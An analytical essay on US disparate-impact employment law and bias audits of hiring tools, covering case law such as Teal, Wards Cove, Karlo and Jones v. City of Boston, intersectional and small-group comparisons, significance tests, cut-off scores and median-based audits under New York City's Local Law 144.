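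Powell was right that the theory depends on group figures. But the promotions don't show whether the exam picked good supervisors, and the state was trying to avoid having to prove that it did. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 12 more of them would have reached the next stage. The pass rates are direct evidence about the exam, while the bottom line also reflects what the state did after it was sued.

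He made his best point in a footnote. The ruling covered an exam that people had to pass before the state would consider them for promotion. If the state had instead treated the exam score as one factor in a single decision, only the final promotions would have counted. It could then have promoted six Black and 40 white candidates (12.5% and 15.4% of each group, an impact ratio of 0.81) with less legal risk, although that is five fewer Black supervisors than Connecticut actually appointed.

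Correcting a disparity at the last stage has also become riskier. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.68 at the exam stage takes less legal risk by checking or replacing the exam before the next round than by adjusting the outcome by race afterward.

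The agencies never removed the bottom-line policy from the Guidelines, so for more than 40 years an employer could satisfy a federal investigator with a figure that would not protect it from a lawsuit by one of its workers. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda called for final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive guidelines, effective in January 2027. *Teal* would survive the rescission because it interprets Title VII itself.

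### Naming the practice at fault

*Teal* lets a worker challenge one stage of a process, and later in the 1980s the Court began to require workers to do so. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), it held that disparate-impact claims can cover subjective decisions, such as a supervisor's opinion of who deserves promotion. Four justices added that the worker is responsible for "isolating and identifying the specific employment practices" behind a disparity. A majority adopted this requirement a year later in *Wards Cove*, the case about Alaskan salmon canneries.

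The cannery workers had compared the racial makeup of the cannery jobs, held mostly by nonwhite workers, with that of the better noncannery jobs, held mostly by white workers. That comparison pools the effects of everything that might lead someone into either kind of job, including where the company recruits, what it requires, whom its managers prefer and who wants the work. The Court sent the case back for evidence that specific elements of the hiring process had caused the disparity. Otherwise, it said, employers could be liable for "the myriad of innocent causes" of an imbalance, and many would resort to quotas.

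The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed *Wards Cove* on who must prove business necessity but kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, with an exception. If the worker can show that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This might apply when a panel of managers discusses test scores, interviews and references and then votes without recording how much each counted.

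The requirement is fair to an employer with nine sound steps and one bad one, because the employer doesn't have to justify all ten and can fix the step at fault. But the worker needs each step's pass rates by group, and usually only the employer has them. The worker must also prove that the exception applies.

### Automated tools with many steps

Hiring software can put several steps between an application and a recruiter. In a hypothetical tool, a chatbot asks about availability, one program scores the résumé, a game tests memory and another program rates a recorded interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply. At each step, 80% of the remaining men and 72% of the remaining women go forward, so every step has an impact ratio of 0.90. About 410 men and 269 women reach the end, and the ratio for the whole tool is 0.66.

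Applicants do better here under a rule that looks at the whole process than under the particular-practice requirement, which lets the employer say that every step meets the four-fifths threshold. A rejected woman might still show that a gap of eight percentage points among 2,000 people at one step is statistically significant, but she would need the figures for that step.

The advantage switches if one step is harsh and a later one makes up for it, as in Connecticut. Suppose the résumé program has a ratio of 0.6, but recruiters then choose women from the shortlist more often than men, making the final rates equal. The bottom-line policy protects this employer from the agencies. Under *Teal*, a woman rejected by the résumé program can still challenge it, if she can find out that it rejected her.

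The vendor can also drop the earlier cut-offs, add the four scores together and reject everyone below a single mark, as in the arrangement Powell described in his footnote. An applicant could treat the total score as the particular practice, but she would then have to show a disparity in the final results. If the résumé program marked women down and the memory game made up the difference, the final results would show no disparity. A software vendor may be able to make this change through a setting, whereas an employer in the 1970s would have had to redesign its hiring process.

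The software determines whether the parts of a combined score can be separated. If the tool adds four scores with fixed weights, the vendor can rerun last year's applicants without the résumé score and count how many more women would have passed. If a single model combines the résumé, the game results and the recording, the effect of each may depend on the others, and there may be no single correct way to divide the disparity among them. Burrows's warning about tools that nobody can explain could then count against the employer. A company that cannot say why its software rejects people has a weak basis for insisting that a worker identify the faulty component, and it may have to justify the tool as a whole.

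The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make the worker's task harder. It calls for "robust causality", meaning that from the pleading stage onward the worker must show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. At the pleading stage, a worker normally can't yet demand the employer's data. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but if they followed it, a woman rejected by the four-step tool would have to name the step responsible when all she has is a rejection email. A law that requires audits could fix much of this by requiring the impact ratio of each step as well as the whole process, since a tool that records every score can produce both.

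## Which groups are compared

Even an audit that reports an impact ratio for every hiring step covers only the groups chosen for comparison. The audited party usually decides how finely to divide its applicants, which group to measure the others against, and which groups are too small to report.

### Passing by sex and by race

A hypothetical screening tool assesses 1,000 applicants and passes these numbers:

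| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Women | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |
| Total | 400 of 800 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

The impact ratio is 0.88 for women and 0.90 for Black applicants, so the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule both by sex and by race. But Black women pass at half the rate of Black men. The comparison by race doesn't show this because the high pass rate of Black men raises the overall rate for Black applicants. The comparison by sex doesn't show it because white women outnumber Black women four to one, so the overall rate for women mostly reflects theirs.

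The Uniform Guidelines do not require the company to look for this gap. In the questions and answers that also defined an applicant, reproduced in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies told employers to compare men with women and racial groups with each other. They said employers did not have to compare combinations of race and sex, such as Black women with white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup that combined them.

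That reasoning is weak even for a tool with no special bias against Black women. Suppose a tool passes women at 0.85 times the rate of men of the same race, and Black applicants at 0.85 times the rate of white applicants of the same sex. If all four groups are the same size, both required comparisons give 0.85. But Black women pass at only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, times the rate of white men.

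The agencies added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. They also told employers to record sex together with race, so that an investigator could check the combinations. The company therefore has all the numbers in the table, but it has no duty to compare the combinations of race and sex.

A company can also hide a disparity by merging racial groups. In an example from the agencies, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratio for American Indians is 0.75. Suppose 300 Black, 300 Hispanic and 100 American Indian people apply, and the employer merges them into a single "minority" group. The merged group has a hiring rate of 48.9% and a ratio of 0.81. The Guidelines call for separate records, which rules out this merger, but a law that let companies define their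 own categories would allow it.

### The law on combined groups

In 1976 a federal court in Missouri considered whether Black women could sue for discrimination against them as Black women. General Motors had hired white women for years before it hired Black women in any number. When it laid off workers by seniority, Black women were among the first to go, and Emma DeGraffenreid and others sued. The trial court held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", as quoted by the appeals court in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. General Motors could therefore answer the sex claim by pointing to white women and the race claim by pointing to Black men.

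In a passage quoted by the Women's History Network, the trial court feared that new protected classes could be created without end, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In 1977 the appeals court upheld the result under Title VII because the law protects genuine seniority systems, but it did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning.

Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took the opposite view in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had lost a promotion to a Black man at an agency where women held many similar jobs. The court held that a Black woman can have a valid discrimination claim even if her employer treats Black men and white women fairly. Title VII forbids discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex "or" national origin, and the court read "or" to cover any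 or all of them.

Some legislatures have since passed laws on discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. Britain's Equality Act 2010 included a provision for direct discrimination claims based on two characteristics combined. The limit of two would have kept the number of combinations manageable, but the government decided in 2011 not to bring the provision into force. California amended its civil rights laws in 2024 to cover any combination of protected characteristics.

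The Missouri court was right that combinations multiply quickly. Two sexes and the Guidelines' five racial and ethnic groups make 10 combinations. Dividing each at age 40 makes 20, and dividing those by disability makes 40. This growth is a poor reason to reject a lawsuit, because a court only has to consider the group that the worker says her employer harmed. It is a bigger problem for an audit law, which has to specify, before anyone complains, which ratios companies must calculate. The only combinations New York City's Local Law 144 covers are those of sex with race or ethnicity.

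### The comparison group

Because an impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, the four-fifths rule protects whichever group has the lowest rate, even if that group is white men. A company free to choose might prefer to compare each group with the average. If the employer in the agencies' example also had 600 white applicants, it would hire 54% of all applicants. The American Indian rate of 45% is 0.75 times the white rate but 0.83 times the average, because the groups with low rates pull the average down.

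But using the highest rate means a tiny group can set the standard by luck. Suppose five Native Hawaiians also apply to this employer, and it hires four of them. The highest rate is now 80%, so the ratio drops from 1.0 to 0.75 for white applicants and from 0.85 to 0.64 for Black applicants, even though the employer treated both groups exactly as before. The agencies avoid this problem in their example by assuming that each group makes up more than 2% of the local labor force. A minimum size for the comparison group is a sensible fix if the company sets it before seeing the rates.

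### Workers over 50

Age has no natural categories, so someone has to choose where to divide it. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 or older, and the obvious comparison is between them and everyone younger. But suppose a company lays off 10% of its workers under 40, 4% of those in their forties and 16% of those aged 50 or over. If the two older groups are the same size, the company lays off 10% of its protected workers, the same rate as for workers under 40.

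Federal appeals courts disagree about whether workers over 50 can sue for disparate impact. Pittsburgh Glass Works, which makes automotive glass, laid off about 100 salaried employees in March 2009. It let unit directors decide whom to dismiss, gave them no written guidelines, and did not check the results for disparate impact. Several dismissed workers over 50 sued. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Pennsylvania and neighboring states, ruled that the plaintiffs could compare workers over 50 with everyone younger.

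The court relied on the wording of the ADEA, which forbids an employer to harm an employee "because of such individual's age". In a 1996 case about a 56-year-old replaced by another worker over 40, the Supreme Court had held that this wording bans discrimination based on age, and that the age-40 threshold only limits who can sue. The Third Circuit also relied on *Teal*. Treating workers in their forties well did not excuse harming those over 50, just as promoting other Black employees had not excused Connecticut's exam. If workers over 50 could not sue, the court added, the law would give the least protection to the oldest workers, who need it most.

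Three other appeals courts had ruled the other way. The Second Circuit, in *Lowe v. Commack Union Free School District* (1989), objected that any worker could define a group as everyone his or her own age or older, then look for a disparity affecting that group. It imagined an 85-year-old suing an employer whose new hires were all in their late seventies. The Sixth Circuit followed *Lowe* in an unpublished 1991 opinion.

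In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1999), the Eighth Circuit considered a company that had laid off 13.7% of its employees aged 55 or over and 5.4% of those under 55. The court thought the risk of extra lawsuits was no reason to reject a reading of the statute that allowed claims based on age subgroups. It objected instead that a worker could win such a claim even if the layoffs had favored people over 40 as a whole, and that employers would have to equalize results across a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups". To do that, an employer might have to consider age when choosing whom to lay off, which the ADEA forbids.

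The Third Circuit answered that the first objection repeated the bottom-line defense. It answered the second by noting that a disparity alone does not make an employer liable. The worker must identify a specific practice and show a significant disparity. The employer can still win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity under Title VII. The court also saw good reason to exclude groups with an upper age limit, such as workers aged 50 to 55, because the ADEA protects older workers from being treated worse than younger ones.

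The Third Circuit reads the statute better, but the Eighth Circuit's worry that employers would adjust layoffs by age is realistic. Employers' groups supporting Pittsburgh Glass Works told the Third Circuit that companies already adjust their decisions to avoid disparate impact, and that the ruling would make this more costly. *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases* (McAllister, 2019) described the lower courts as still split.

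The two sides in *Karlo* also disagreed about the statistics. The workers' expert, Michael Campion, found that employees over 45, over 50 and over 55 were each more likely than younger ones to lose their jobs. The company's expert, James Rosenberger, said that Campion had tested five age groups and should have applied the *Bonferroni procedure*, which divides the usual 5% limit on false alarms by the number of comparisons. None of Campion's results met the resulting 1% limit. Campion replied that he had tested only four groups and that Rosenberger had added the fifth, people aged 60 or over. That group had 14 dismissals, which Campion said were too few to show anything. He also argued that because nearly all of his tests were significant, they were similar to repeated experiments.

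The trial judge called Campion's method "data-snooping, plain and simple" and excluded it. The Third Circuit held that the judge had applied too strict a standard and sent the question back.

Both experts overstated their case, because the groups overlap. A dismissed 57-year-old counts in the over-45, over-50 and over-55 groups, so three significant results are much weaker evidence than they would be if they came from separate experiments. For the same reason, five overlapping tests are less likely to produce a false alarm than five independent ones, and the Bonferroni procedure is stricter than it needs to be. A better check is to see whether the result holds at many age cutoffs, or to use a model that treats age as continuous and needs no groups.

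Pittsburgh Glass Works and its supporters feared that workers would "gerrymander" age groups to create a disparity. A company auditing itself has the opposite incentive, and can report only a comparison that splits workers at age 40, even if it also tried splitting them at 50.

### Groups below 2%

Under the Guidelines, most larger employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year, but only for groups that make up at least 2% of the area's labor force or 2% of the employer's workforce. The exemption for smaller groups appears in the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016). For hiring, the agencies' questions and answers also include groups that make up more than 2% of applicants.

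The agencies added the exemption to reduce paperwork, after reviewing comments on a 1977 draft and an instruction from President Carter to limit the burden on regulated businesses, as they explained in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978). Employers with more than 100 employees must still record the race of people in smaller groups but do not have to calculate the ratios.

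The 2% line is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to test. A group that makes up 2% of 50,000 applicants has 1,000 people, which is plenty, while a group that makes up 20% of 20 applicants has only four. Whether a group reaches 2% also depends on which labor market the employer uses, which the parties disputed in *Hazelwood*. Near a reservation, American Indians might make up more than 2% of a county's labor force but less than 2% of the state's.

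Suppose 900 of the 50,000 applicants (1.8%) are American Indians, and 25% of them pass, compared with 50% of everyone else. If they had passed at the same rate as the others, 225 more of them would have gone forward. Because the group is so small, leaving it out barely affects the company's overall pass rate, and the published figures would not reveal the problem. Applying the same 2% cutoff to combinations of race and sex would exclude even more people. A racial group that makes up 3% of applicants and is half women would split into two groups of 1.5%, and both would be left out. New York City later adopted the 2% figure for its bias audits.

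A small group can genuinely be too small to test, however. Suppose the pass rate for most applicants is 50%, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a group whose true rate is 40%. The auditor also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the group's true rate is 50%. If the rest of the pool is large enough for its rate to be treated as known, the number of people needed from the small group is approximately:

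n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 194

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% chances. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, the company needs about 9,700 applicants in total, which would take almost ten years at 1,000 a year. But if the group's true pass rate is 30%, the formula requires only 47 people from the group. A rule that drops small groups can therefore hide severe disparities that would be fairly easy to detect.

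The Guidelines' exception for small numbers is better because it delays the decision instead of dropping the group. The agencies would infer adverse impact if the lower rate persisted. An employer with too few selections is supposed to keep collecting data until it can rule out adverse impact or the job changes substantially.

### Searching every subgroup

Computer scientists took up the problem of combined groups in the 2010s. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a population split evenly by race and sex, and a program that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman and every white man.

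They proposed checking a very large set of groups, defined by combinations of protected attributes, against a single limit:

(group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is the largest value the auditor will tolerate. In the table at the start of this section, women make up half the applicants and pass at a rate three percentage points below the overall rate of 49%, so their value is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. Black women make up a tenth of the applicants and are 19 points below, for a value of 0.019.

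Multiplying by the group's share makes the check feasible, because an auditor cannot measure tiny groups accurately. As a result, the data needed grows roughly in line with the number of attributes, even though each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. But the multiplication also makes the check less sensitive to disparities affecting small groups. If a company rejected every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the value would be only about 0.010, lower than for the three-point gap affecting women.

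Finding the worst-treated group can also take a lot of computing. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts an outcome somewhat better than chance, a known problem in machine learning. If a rule based only on race, sex and age can predict who passes, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual pass rate. No efficient method is likely to solve every case, but standard techniques such as regression often work. The researchers used them to train models with roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes. In later experiments, reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making models fairer often satisfied checks on single attributes but left substantial disparities for combinations.

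An auditor who checks only sex and race can therefore miss serious harm. But Kearns and colleagues pointed out that with no limit on the groups, every imperfect tool fails, because someone can define a group after the fact as the people the tool got wrong. Even a modest number of groups produces false alarms. If ten groups of 50 people all have a true pass rate of 50%, the highest observed pass rate will typically be about 61% and the lowest about 39%, an impact ratio of 0.64 from chance alone. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons raises the sample needed in the earlier calculation from 194 people to about 330.

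One compromise is to require a fixed list of groups, including the main combinations, and to let the auditor search more widely in a random half of the data. Any disparity found in that search counts only if it also appears in the other half. In the example of 1,000 applicants, each half would contain about 50 Black women, just about enough to confirm a gap as wide as theirs. A group of 20 would have only about ten people in each half, so the auditor would have to wait for more applicants or combine data from several years.

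## Cut-off scores, metrics and significance tests

After choosing which applicants, jobs and groups to compare, a company has to decide how to measure the gap between the groups. The impact ratio measures the size of the gap, while a significance test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap that large. The same tool can pass one check and fail the other, and either result can change if the company moves the cut-off score.

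### Size and chance

The usual significance test for selection rates is the *two-proportion z-test*:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and p is the selection rate for everyone combined. The bottom of the fraction estimates how much the gap would typically vary by chance if both groups had the same prospects. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance would produce a value that extreme only about 5% of the time.

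| | Group X passes | Group Y passes | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Large employer | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,250 of 5,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| Identity check | 490 of 500 (98%) | 460 of 500 (92%) | 0.94 | 4.4 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. The large employer satisfies the rule, even though group Y got 250 fewer places because of the gap and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a million times.

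The identity check also satisfies the rule, although group Y fails it four times as often as group X. If the company compared failure rates instead of pass rates, the ratio would be 0.25. The z-test avoids this problem because its result is the same size whether the company counts passes or failures.

A disadvantage of the z-test is that its result depends heavily on the amount of data. If selection rates stay the same, quadrupling the number of people doubles z. For the warehouse company's March results, z was 1.4. If April's results were identical, z for the two months together would be 2.0. A company that hopes to find no significant gap can therefore audit one month instead of two and accurately describe the result as "not statistically significant".

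A company can also choose which significance test to use. If 13 of 20 men and six of 20 women pass, a z-test gives a z of 2.2 and a probability of about 2.7% that a gap at least that wide would arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of approximating them, puts the probability at 5.6%, just over the usual 5% limit. The z-test is equivalent here to the chi-squared test. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that courts consider both the chi-squared test and Fisher's test reliable, and have to decide between them when their results conflict. Fisher's test is safer for groups this small, but a company should choose its test before it sees either result.

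A confidence interval for the impact ratio gives more information than a pass-or-fail result from either check. For the small employer, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.47, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disparity against group Y to a substantial one against group X. For the large employer, it runs from 0.86 to 0.94, so there is almost certainly a real gap that is smaller than the four-fifths rule is meant to catch.

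### Two or three standard deviations

The courts took their standard for statistical significance from a case about jury selection. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Texas county where about 79% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years, the county summoned 870 people for grand jury duty, of whom 339 (39%) were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations.

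The Court remarked in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt that a selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations". The z-test calculates this number of standard deviations. Judge William Kayatta pointed out in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that the phrase is odd for a legal standard: "Every number greater than two or three is greater than two."

Three months later, the Court used the same test in *Hazelwood*, the case about Black teachers in suburban St. Louis. The district hired about 1.7 standard deviations fewer Black teachers than expected if the labor market excluded the city, and about 6.5 fewer if it included the city, so the test could not settle the dispute over which market to use.

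Most federal courts now accept 1.96 standard deviations, or a 5% chance, as enough. They disagree about whether the gap must also be large.

### Jones v. City of Boston

Starting in 1999, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers fired after testing positive for cocaine, denied using the drug. They argued that the test gave false positives for types of hair common among Black people. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests of Black officers and cadets were positive (1.3%), compared with 30 of about 10,800 tests of white officers and cadets (0.3%).

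Califano and Kappelman (2012), two employment lawyers, reported that the trial judge compared pass rates and found the Black rate to be at least 97% of the white rate. He refused to consider failure rates because the four-fifths rule refers to "selection", not "exclusion". The lawyers advised employers that looking at the same data differently "may yield a more favorable outcome". This is sound advice for a defendant, but it also shows why letting an audited party choose its own metric is a problem.

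The First Circuit, which hears appeals from most of New England, reversed the decision. The gap over the eight years was more than seven standard deviations. Judge Kayatta used a hypothetical police department to show a flaw in the four-fifths rule. If a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers fired 90 Black officers and no white ones, 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, and the department would satisfy the rule. Comparing dismissal rates instead would create the opposite problem, because firing one Black officer and no white ones would violate the rule.

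The court took seriously the argument for a minimum gap size. If a coin lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips, the result is statistically significant but hardly matters. The Uniform Guidelines also mention practical significance. A very small gap is unlikely to reflect hidden intent, and an employer that tries to remove it may be unable to tell whether it has succeeded.

But the judges knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, and thought that a standard based on impressions would be unpredictable. They also argued that how much a gap matters depends on what happens to the people affected. One percentage point matters more if workers lose their careers over alleged drug use than if they score slightly lower on one part of a promotion exam. They held that workers who show a statistically significant gap need not also show that it is practically significant.

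A court in Chicago had taken a similar approach in 2001, according to DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*. But in 1991 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had rejected a claim because the gap, though statistically significant, was of "limited magnitude". Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued that courts should require practical significance.

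The First Circuit's rule is reasonable for a lawsuit, because a significant gap only obliges the employer to justify its practice. Boston later did so, at least in part. According to NT Lakis' *Hair testing ruling by First Circuit illustrates challenge of defending selection practice*, the same court held in 2016 that the hair test was job-related but left a jury to decide whether the department should have used follow-up urine tests to catch false positives.

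The rule would work badly as the pass mark for an audit of widely used software. If a tool scores a million men and a million women and passes 50.0% of the men and 49.8% of the women, z is 2.8. Nearly every such tool would fail, so the audit would not help identify the harmful ones. An audit law can avoid the First Circuit's difficulty by setting in advance the smallest difference that counts as a failure for each kind of decision, with a stricter limit for dismissals than for invitations to interview.

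*Jones* also showed a weakness in the z-test. The gap was significant in only three of the eight years taken separately. It was 2.01 standard deviations in 2003 and 1.95 in 2006, just above and just below the usual threshold, so some of the officers needed the figure for all the years combined. The department objected that it had tested many of the same people every year, while the test assumes that each result is independent of the others. The court rejected the objection because the department had not developed it properly. The objection was still a good one, and it applies to software that scores the same person for many jobs. If the warehouse company's 200 applicants each applied for four jobs and got the same result every time, counting all 800 results would raise z from 1.4 to 2.8 without adding any information.

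### The four-fifths rule in software

Many computer scientists learned about adverse impact from a formula. In a common definition, a dataset has "disparate impact" if:

(selection rate of the minority group) ÷ (selection rate of the majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues argue that this confuses one enforcement guideline with a whole body of law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a worker to win a discrimination case. They also found that popular software packages for checking fairness had adopted the formula, so developers who have never read the Guidelines may take 0.8 for the legal limit.

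The formula and the rule also give different ratios when the majority group does not have the highest rate. Suppose a tool passes 60% of Asian applicants, 45% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and most applicants are white. The formula gives 40 ÷ 45 = 0.89 for Black applicants. Under the Guidelines, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67.

A developer who relies on the formula may stop looking for a better version of a tool that scores 0.81, although a worker could still sue over a significant gap. The developer may also weaken a useful test because its ratio was 0.70 in a sample of only 20 people.

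Watkins and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the metric "irrelevant" to a legal finding. Kayatta noted that the Supreme Court in *Ricci* cited the four-fifths rule, along with pass rates of 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for Black and Hispanic candidates, as support for a disparity that nobody disputed. The ratio is a useful early warning, and a low ratio from a large sample is strong evidence.

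Federal agencies are abandoning the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, says it removed references to them from its regulations after the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026. If other agencies do the same, companies will have less reason to treat 0.8 as a safe level, and the courts' significance tests will matter more.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take the warehouse company's reasoning test in a year. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the men average 60 and the women 57.5. The gap of 2.5 points stays the same throughout this table, and only the cut-off changes:

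| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 96.0% | 0.98 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 40.1% | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.54 | 1.8 |

The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a small difference between averages becomes a large relative difference among the highest scorers. At a cut-off of 80, only 23 men and 12 women pass. The two checks also conflict at the top and bottom of the table. A cut-off of 40 produces a very good ratio but a significant gap, while a cut-off of 80 produces a very poor ratio but no significant gap.

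A company with a ratio of 0.67 can therefore raise it to 0.92 by lowering its cut-off from 70 to 50. This may be a real improvement. If people who score 50 supervise a warehouse as well as people who score 70, the company was rejecting good candidates for no reason. But about 81% of applicants would now pass, and the company would have to choose among them some other way. If it interviews only the highest scorers, the effective cut-off stays the same.

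Courts have required employers to justify the cut-off separately from the test. *Association Against Discrimination in Employment v. City of Bridgeport* concerned a 1975 firefighters' exam that 9% of minority candidates passed, compared with 27% of other candidates. The trial judge ruled that the city had not shown the exam to be job-related, partly because of how it had chosen the passing score.

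The Second Circuit considered a similar problem in a 1980 case about New York City's police exam, where the city had set the cut-off to produce the number of recruits it needed. The court held that an employer violates Title VII if a cut-off "unrelated to job performance" has racially disparate results. Later courts have quoted that line, according to Syfert, a legal citation index. Much hiring software works like New York's exam. A recruiter with time for 30 interviews takes the 30 highest scores, so the cut-off depends on the recruiter's available time and changes from one job to the next.

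The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make such cut-offs much easier to defend. Under it, aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for requirements with no plausible connection to the job. The warehouse company could then probably defend a cut-off of 70 as easily as one of 50, and would have little reason to find out which was the better predictor.

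### Measuring at the median

Some software produces a score and leaves the cut-off to each employer, so an auditor may not know which cut-off to test. New York City's rules for bias audits therefore have the auditor calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then compare those shares. An earlier draft of the rules would have compared average scores.

In the warehouse example, the median for all 2,000 people is 58.75. About 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above it, for a ratio of 0.82. An employer that interviews people who score 70 or more would have a ratio of 0.67, but the audit would report 0.82.

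An audit that uses the median as its cut-off can also miss a disparity entirely. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for an AI auditing company, considered two groups with the same average but different spreads. Suppose both average 50, with a standard deviation of 6 for group X and 14 for group Y. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio is 1.0 whether the auditor compares average scores or uses the median as the cut-off. At a cut-off of 60, 5% of group X and 24% of group Y pass, so the ratio for group X is 0.20. At a cut-off of 40, group Y does worse, with a ratio of 0.80.

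To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers obtained data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. It had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used a cut-off of 50. The researchers calculated impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons, first at the median and then at the company's cut-off. In four of the 20, at least one group was below 0.8 on one measure but not on the other:

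| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Model 3, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Model 5, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 |

These results support a milder criticism than the theoretical example does. The measures agreed in 16 comparisons, and for model 1 they fell on opposite sides of an arbitrary line but differed by less than 0.02. The differences for models 3 and 5 were larger, at around 0.10. The company's real cut-off was also fairly close to the middle of the scale, so an employer that takes only the top 5% of candidates could see much larger differences.

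Filippi and colleagues proposed measuring the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under model 3, the average was 0.74, and the ratio reached 0.8 at only 33% of cut-offs. These measures are harder to manipulate by choosing a favorable cut-off, but they give as much weight to rejecting 5% of candidates as to rejecting 95%. The researchers accept that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it. A vendor with many customers could publish the ratio at several points, such as the top 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and each employer could look up the one closest to its own cut-off.

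### Adjusting scores by group

An employer can also change the scores without changing the test or the cut-off. The best-known example involves the General Aptitude Test Battery, a Labor Department test that state employment offices used to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. In the 1980s, many offices converted each person's raw score into a percentile within their own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else), a practice called *within-group norming*.

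In the warehouse example, norming scores by sex would put a woman who scored 62.5 at the 69th percentile for women. A man with the same score would be at the 60th percentile for men and would need 65 to reach the 69th. If the company took everyone above the 69th percentile, 31% of each group would pass and the impact ratio would be 1.0. This would have the same effect as a cut-off of 62.5 for women and 65 for men.

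In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended some adjustment of the aptitude scores. Black and Hispanic workers differed less from white workers in job performance than in test scores, so a single cut-off turned away capable Black and Hispanic workers more often than capable white ones. Opponents objected that two people who gave the same answers got different scores because of their race. Both points are correct, so better statistics could not resolve the dispute.

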